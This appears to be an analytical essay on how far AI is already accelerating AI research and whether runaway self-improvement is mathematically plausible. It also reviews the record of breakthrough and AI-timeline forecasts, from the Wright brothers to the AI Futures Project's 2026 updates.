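Cotra compares a tenfold increase in research labour to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate with each other.

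Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but people judge such things poorly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticised its sample size, question wording and interpretation. It also cited its own past research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

The volume of code gives a more cautious estimate. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) found that all the standard economic models imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. If agents write longer programs for the same job, the eightfold increase in code overstates the increase in work done.

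### Agents, experiments and failures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human workday. That total adds up the time of many agents running at once, including those started by other agents.

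Running time is a poor measure of research. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends a day finding an important improvement. The figure could also understate the agents' contribution, since an agent may finish in an hour what takes a person a day.

OpenAI's success rates are more informative. From January to July, agents generally improved at tasks of several difficulty levels. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose result it could establish, which are probably easier than the rest. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output, so people still chose which ideas to pursue.

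In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose as the use of agents grew, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over the same period and could have caused the increase.

Experiments already used most of OpenAI's computing before agents became common. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models rather than final training runs of released models. Researchers also readily use computing that becomes available, as they did after new security rules in August 2026. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, its most advanced class of model, might have critical hacking abilities, so it required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. In the following week, computing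 for reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing.

Companies say much less about how many experiments fail. One of the few public counts comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who let an AI agent tune a small language model for about two days in March 2026. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, so roughly 97% of its attempts failed. Each test took only minutes, so each failure used little computing time. The same failure rate would be very expensive at the scale of a frontier model, though the rate there might be quite different.

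Other automated projects report only the final score. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on how a weaker model can train a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak teacher's performance and what the strong model could achieve with ideal training. People closed 23% of the gap in seven days, while the copies closed 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and $18,000 of computing. This is an impressive result on a task with a precise score, but it gives no estimate of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

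If an AI system chose experiments well enough to raise their success rate from 3% to 6%, a company would gain as many successes as it would from doubling its computing power.

### When improvements arrive at random

The smooth equation has no failures or lucky breaks. Li and colleagues added chance by having ideas arrive one at a time at random, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. Each idea multiplies A by a fixed factor, and the average wait for the next one shrinks as A grows. They prove that whether a runaway happens in this model still depends only on whether r exceeds 1, though chance does affect the date.

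They start with growth of one doubling per 4.5 months, or 0.154 per month in logarithmic terms. With λ − β at 0.39, the smooth equation reaches infinity after

1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months

Growth speeds up during the first doubling, so it takes only 3.9 months. If it took 4.5 months, the answer would be 19 months. The next table uses the same starting growth rate but divides progress into ideas of different sizes.

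| Gain from each idea | Average time to the runaway | Range containing 90% of cases | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Twofold | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

When progress consists of many small ideas, good and bad luck average out and the date is quite predictable. The date is less predictable when each idea brings a tenfold improvement, because the first wait takes 15 of the 25 months on average and can easily be much shorter or longer. In the search at the start, luck moved the date by only a few years even if a trillion attempts had to fail. The rate of attempts in that search grew steadily whatever happened, whereas a late idea here also delays everything that depends on it.

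Observing progress reduces the forecast's uncertainty only in proportion to the expected time left. With twofold ideas, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the standard deviation is always 37% of the expected time left.

Large ideas would also make a runaway hard to recognise in time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the normal rate of ideas and exactly how fast it would rise in a runaway, and who wants at most a 5% chance of error. If each idea gives a 1% gain, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take 6.6 months on average and leave about ten months. If each idea doubles A, the observer needs only nine, but these take 17.3 months on average and leave only 1.7. METR has a harder task because it doesn't know the normal rate exactly and sees benchmark scores instead of individual ideas.

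Uncertainty about r matters even more than luck. Li and colleagues chose a distribution for r that matches the interval of 0.727 to 2.094, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the runaway is certain to come, and the median wait in the smooth model is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of r only just above 1 produce extremely long waits. Similarly, Zhan and colleagues' failure counts had an infinite mean because a few very hard problems dominated the average.

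All these figures are illustrations, not forecasts, as Li and colleagues say. Nobody has measured the typical size of an idea in AI research. The model also leaves out data and computing as separate limits, and it holds r constant.

### Why a delay prevents the infinity

A new idea does not help AI systems do research until a company has trained a model with it and deployed that model. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay between finding an idea and using it, however short, prevents A from reaching infinity in finite time. If the delay is three months, for example, the AI systems doing research during those months were all built with earlier ideas. Their number is finite, so they can make only finite progress before the next batch arrives.

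The philosopher Toby Ord had reached a similar conclusion in August, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He shows that growth towards infinity requires the time for each trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. He also describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

Growth with a delay belongs to that class, but it would still be fast. With r at 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. If software had doubled ten times by some date, it would have doubled twenty times about half a year later and forty times half a year after that. Strong AI needs only a finite amount of progress, so the theorem gives little reassurance to anyone worried about how soon it could arrive.

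Companies could also slow the runaway growth by diverting AI labour to other work, such as safety research. Diverting a constant share would only postpone it. In the illustration, keeping growth exponential would require the diverted share to rise to 47% when software is ten times as capable and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI improving AI is far too weak to cause runaway progress. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of other technologies. But he calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. His reasons are that real research is harder than benchmark tasks, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the present pace takes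 exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed merely to stop progress from slowing.

In October, Naam (2026) also doubted in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large numbers of agents working in parallel would make up for this or bring dramatic gains. If he is right, λ is well below the 1.40 in the illustration. In March, Lambert (2026) had argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement was real and would bring a year or more of rapid progress, but no sudden takeoff.

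One of Naam's points now looks weaker. In September he saw no signs of runaway acceleration, but less than six weeks later METR published its estimate, using unreleased models that he could not have seen. If feedback has a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, each improvement leads to another one-fifth as large, and the whole series adds only 25% to the original improvement. Feedback that weak is hard to reconcile with AI making progress 1.7 times as fast. But METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so Naam can still object that real research is harder.

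The need for computing is the most serious obstacle to a runaway. A company can run more AI researchers on its chips, but they have to share those chips with the experiments. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and research effort depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45, the weights in Tadepalli's model. If λ is 1.40 for the two together, its value for labour alone is 0.55 × 1.40, or 0.77. That is less than β, so r falls to 0.76 and there is no runaway. With the same λ and β, a runaway would require a weight above 0.72 for labour.

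Even then, with these exponents and steadily growing computing, the feedback would eventually make progress about four times as fast as if better software did not add to research labour. The pace would then level off. A doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore consistent with either a coming runaway or feedback that never produces one.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, weighs the same evidence by splitting the loop into three links: how much a better model adds to research labour, how much extra labour adds to total research effort, and how much extra effort improves the next model. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, a doubled pace already rules out the strictest views of the bottleneck, held by some economists, that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing. But computing could still become the limit a little later,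 which he always considered the most plausible version of the bottleneck.

Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but that an explosion afterwards is "far from inevitable". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts somewhat against the sceptics. However, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Anthropic's computing power was also still growing during the period, so the finding does not show what would happen if that growth stopped.

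Experiments could separate the effects of labour and computing more directly, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued at Epoch AI in 2025 that the debate needs them. A company could, for example, give several teams the same AI tools but different amounts of computing, and compare how much each team improved a model. If the teams with little computing kept up, computing would be a weak bottleneck and runaway progress would be more plausible. If they soon fell behind, the pace of AI research would still depend heavily on how fast companies could build data centres, even with better AI researchers.

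## How well breakthrough dates have been predicted

Nobody has yet published experiments of that kind, so people who have to plan now must rely on forecasts. Past forecasts have put breakthroughs both far too late and far too early. These errors are easier to understand if we separate what each forecaster could measure from what they had to guess.

### Flight, atomic energy and two long waits

In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Wilbur told this story after his success and may have embellished it. A New York Times editorial is firmer evidence of the same mistake. In October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wrights' flight, it mockingly guessed that a working flying machine would take between one million and ten million years.

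Wilbur Wright knew more about flight than almost anyone. But his gliders had just produced much less lift than the published figures implied, and he couldn't tell how long it would take to find out why. That winter the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes themselves.

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that experiments had shown that hopes of releasing atomic energy were "moonshine", according to *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that reading about the speech set him thinking, and that he soon had the idea of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits a nucleus frees more neutrons. The first nuclear reactor ran in December 1942.

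The physics blog Backreaction (2011) finds Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in context, though people often cite it as a great scientist's blunder. Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam from an accelerator, which is a hopeless way to generate power. He also knew how much energy the nucleus held. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes his fear that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. He judged the known method correctly, but his remark was a bad guide to the date because somebody found another method.

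In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades, but seventy years later no fusion power station was operating. Yet fusion research had followed an exponential trend. Researchers measure progress by multiplying a plasma's density, its temperature and how long it holds its energy. From about 1970 to the late 1990s the best value of this product doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as Moore's law. Progress then stalled because the next big step required a much larger and more expensive machine. In 2022 a fusion reaction at an American laser facility produced more energy than the laser light delivered, but the lasers used about a hundred times as much electricity as the reaction produced.

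Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916. In 1981 the physicist Kip Thorne bet a colleague that someone would detect them before 2000, and lost. The LIGO detectors in the United States recorded the first one, from two black holes, in September 2015. By then physicists had a method and could measure how sensitive their instruments were, but they didn't know how often stars collide. In 2010 they estimated that the upgraded detectors would record between 0.4 and 400 mergers of neutron stars a year. Doubling a detector's range lets it cover eight times the volume of space, so this thousandfold uncertainty about the rate meant only a tenfold uncertainty about the range they needed.

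We remember these cases because the forecasts were so wrong. People rarely tell stories about an expert who correctly predicted that something would take thirty years. The cases show that large errors happen in both directions, but to estimate how often, we need a set of forecasts chosen without regard to their outcomes.

### Ninety-five predictions of AI

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, analysed 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012 that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of MIRI had found by searching the online literature. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for developing AI, and the researchers reduced each to a single median date for human-level AI.

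The predicted dates for AI did not converge over time. Excluding dates after 2100, their standard deviation was 26 years. Experts' predictions did not differ noticeably from those of non-experts, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively. More than a third of all predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those whose dates had not yet passed.

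Forecasters could be reasonable to keep predicting that strong AI is about 20 years away. If it had about a 3.5% chance of arriving in any year, the median wait would have been 20 years in 1960 and still 20 years in 2000. The chance of no success between 1956 and 2012 would then have been about 14%, which is low but not absurd. A less flattering explanation is that forecasters choose 20 years because it is soon enough to interest people but too far off for anyone to hold them to it.

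Another common suspicion is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence of this pattern in the collection, though Schmidhuber may have been right to suspect himself of wishful thinking.

The study also explains why expertise helps so little with these predictions. Research on many professions has found that experts judge well when tasks repeat, when problems can be broken into parts and, above all, when they soon learn whether they were right. A researcher who predicted in 1960 that AI would arrive in 1980 got only one piece of feedback and had to wait twenty years for it.

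Forecasters' credentials are a poor guide to their accuracy too. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop included some of the best computer scientists alive, and they had divided the problem sensibly into parts. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction, but those advances took decades. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, but in 1965 he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. Armstrong and colleagues concede that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure.

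The study distinguishes "grind", work with a systematic method, from "insight", which requires new ideas. Managers can often estimate grind quite well. The study uses the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, because it is hard to see how anyone would predict when mathematicians will settle it. Twelve years later, still nobody could. Experts saw no route to a proof in August 2026, and one arrived that November.

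Armstrong and colleagues recommend models over unaided judgement, because a model's assumptions are at least visible. But they note that a model can contain hidden judgements, as in forecasts like Moravec's and Kurzweil's, which rely on hardware trends.

The wording of a question can change experts' forecasts by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, the median was 2116. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from how the researchers understood the questions.

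### Eighteen months of underestimates

Benchmarks give forecasters much faster feedback. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with what happened over the previous 18 months. He had made some of his for a forecasting panel in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
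| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

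Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were generally a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that advances the company heads expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

He traces his own errors to two causes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would continue at that pace or return to the earlier one, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also misread low scores. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so a score that has risen by only two points may soon rise sharply.

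These misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than the table suggests, because a single acceleration caused most of them, which makes them closer to one surprise than to five. Forecasters also do not always err in this direction. In its review of forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores, Epoch AI describes forecasters as "overshooting" and advises them as a group not to change their views much because of it. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now.

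The error was far larger where nobody had a trend to extrapolate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

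The researchers correctly treated insight as a separate question but wrongly assumed that it would come much later. AI systems mastered the measurable problems and solved a famous unmeasurable one within the same few months. A forecaster's claim that some step needs "real insight" is therefore a weak reason to add decades to a predicted date, at least where a computer can check the answers.

### A date that moved away and came back

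The AI Futures Project has published its predicted dates and its reasons in unusual detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, founded the group after writing the 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date on that essay could take it for a slightly garbled history of the four years that followed. In April 2025 the group released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

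The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but its members thought it would probably arrive later. Newspapers often reported the scenario as a confident prediction anyway. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates for AGI given by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than strong AI.

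| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Measured progress caused some of these changes. In 2022, for example, Lifland moved his date from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating how fast AI would improve on two benchmarks. Other changes had little to do with new measurements. In August 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date to the end of 2029 after a conversation with another researcher whose reasoning he found persuasive.

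AI Futures Project pushed its forecast back in late 2025 mostly because it rebuilt its model. With Lifland's settings, the old version had predicted an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. The group attributes about two of the five years to concluding that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. It attributes another two to including the computing that experiments need and expecting slower growth in computing and staff, and the last year to changes in other settings. Only about seven months of the delay came from a measured trend turning out slower than the group had expected.

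In April 2026 the predicted dates moved about 18 months earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that this followed faster growth in METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon he considered necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, though it was a judgement about a threshold that nobody had observed.

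The choice of curve matters even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) compares the group's 33-parameter model with an eight-parameter one. In the larger model, one parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, and changing it could move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Partly for this reason, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers at AI companies already worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that automated coding would correspond to working 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so automated coding would arrive in about May 2028.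 If AI had made programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue gave nearly the same date, although the same people had chosen the uncertain inputs to all three. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admits that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

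### November 2026

Three months later the group was badly surprised. METR's estimate implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, and even Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Lifland and colleagues then all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. With such an AI, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That is close to the median forecast Kokotajlo gave in April 2025.

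When the group rebuilt their model, they lowered their estimate of how much AI would help research before it could replace researchers. This change had caused much of the earlier delay in their forecast, and the surprise was about the same estimate. If METR is right, the help AI gave in November was five months ahead of even the *AI 2027* scenario. The old model contained real mistakes, but its date now looks better than the date from its more careful replacement.

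Several extrapolations support the new forecast. One extrapolates AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends Anthropic employees' estimates of how much faster they work, and gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The dates are within about 16 months of each other, but nearly all depend on evidence from one company.

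The group has also graded *AI 2027* itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. The group itself estimated at the time that research had sped up only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that revenue, a better sign of usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. The objection was sound at the time, but METR's estimate has since resolved much of it.

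In all these forecasts, the group extrapolated something measurable and guessed what value would be enough. The guess matters less as the measured value gets closer to it. Kokotajlo identified two abilities that current AI might lack: learning continuously on the job and learning from little data. He suspected that AI could automate most AI research without either ability and would then help find whatever was missing. To that extent, the group has predicted when AI research will be automated and is relying on that automated research to find any missing ideas quickly.

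### How wide the spread should be

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written before METR's assessment, Ord argues that almost nobody should have either an early or a late date in mind. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AI resembling "a country of geniuses" would almost certainly arrive by 2030, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for when all remote work would be automated. A person with a narrow range has to assume that equally capable people who disagree are very unlikely to be right.

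His second reason is that the experts themselves are unsure. At the time, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He warns that listeners hear "four years" as "between three and five" and will call a forecast discredited when the named year passes uneventfully.

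The first argument depends on the experts being equally reliable. Many of them have hardly studied the question, and some groups' forecasts have been much worse than others' over the past two years. The disagreement has also shrunk. Forethought gives 2032 as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median estimate for AI that learns on the job like a person. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

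Trend forecasts also become more precise as the target gets closer. A forecaster who misjudges the pace of progress by a fifth misses the date by about two years when ten years remain, but by only two or three months when one year remains. Someone who thinks AI has nearly reached the necessary level can reasonably give a narrow range of dates.

That reasoning works only if current methods are enough. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that they will produce strong AI within four years. If they don't, the forecaster expects a missing idea to take 20 years on average, with the same chance of arriving each year. The median is then less than four years away, but a 10% chance remains of waiting more than 27 years. A forecaster can therefore accept the recent trends and keep Ord's long tail. His median of 2038 is harder to defend after the events of 2026.

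Mowshowitz similarly thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat 2027 as the normal expectation. He also thinks a plan is bad if it works only for an early date or only for a late one.

Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its dates conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, which governments may not allow. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly had not. Nardo expects politics to matter more from now on, and a graph of AI capabilities is little help in predicting whether governments will agree to a pause.
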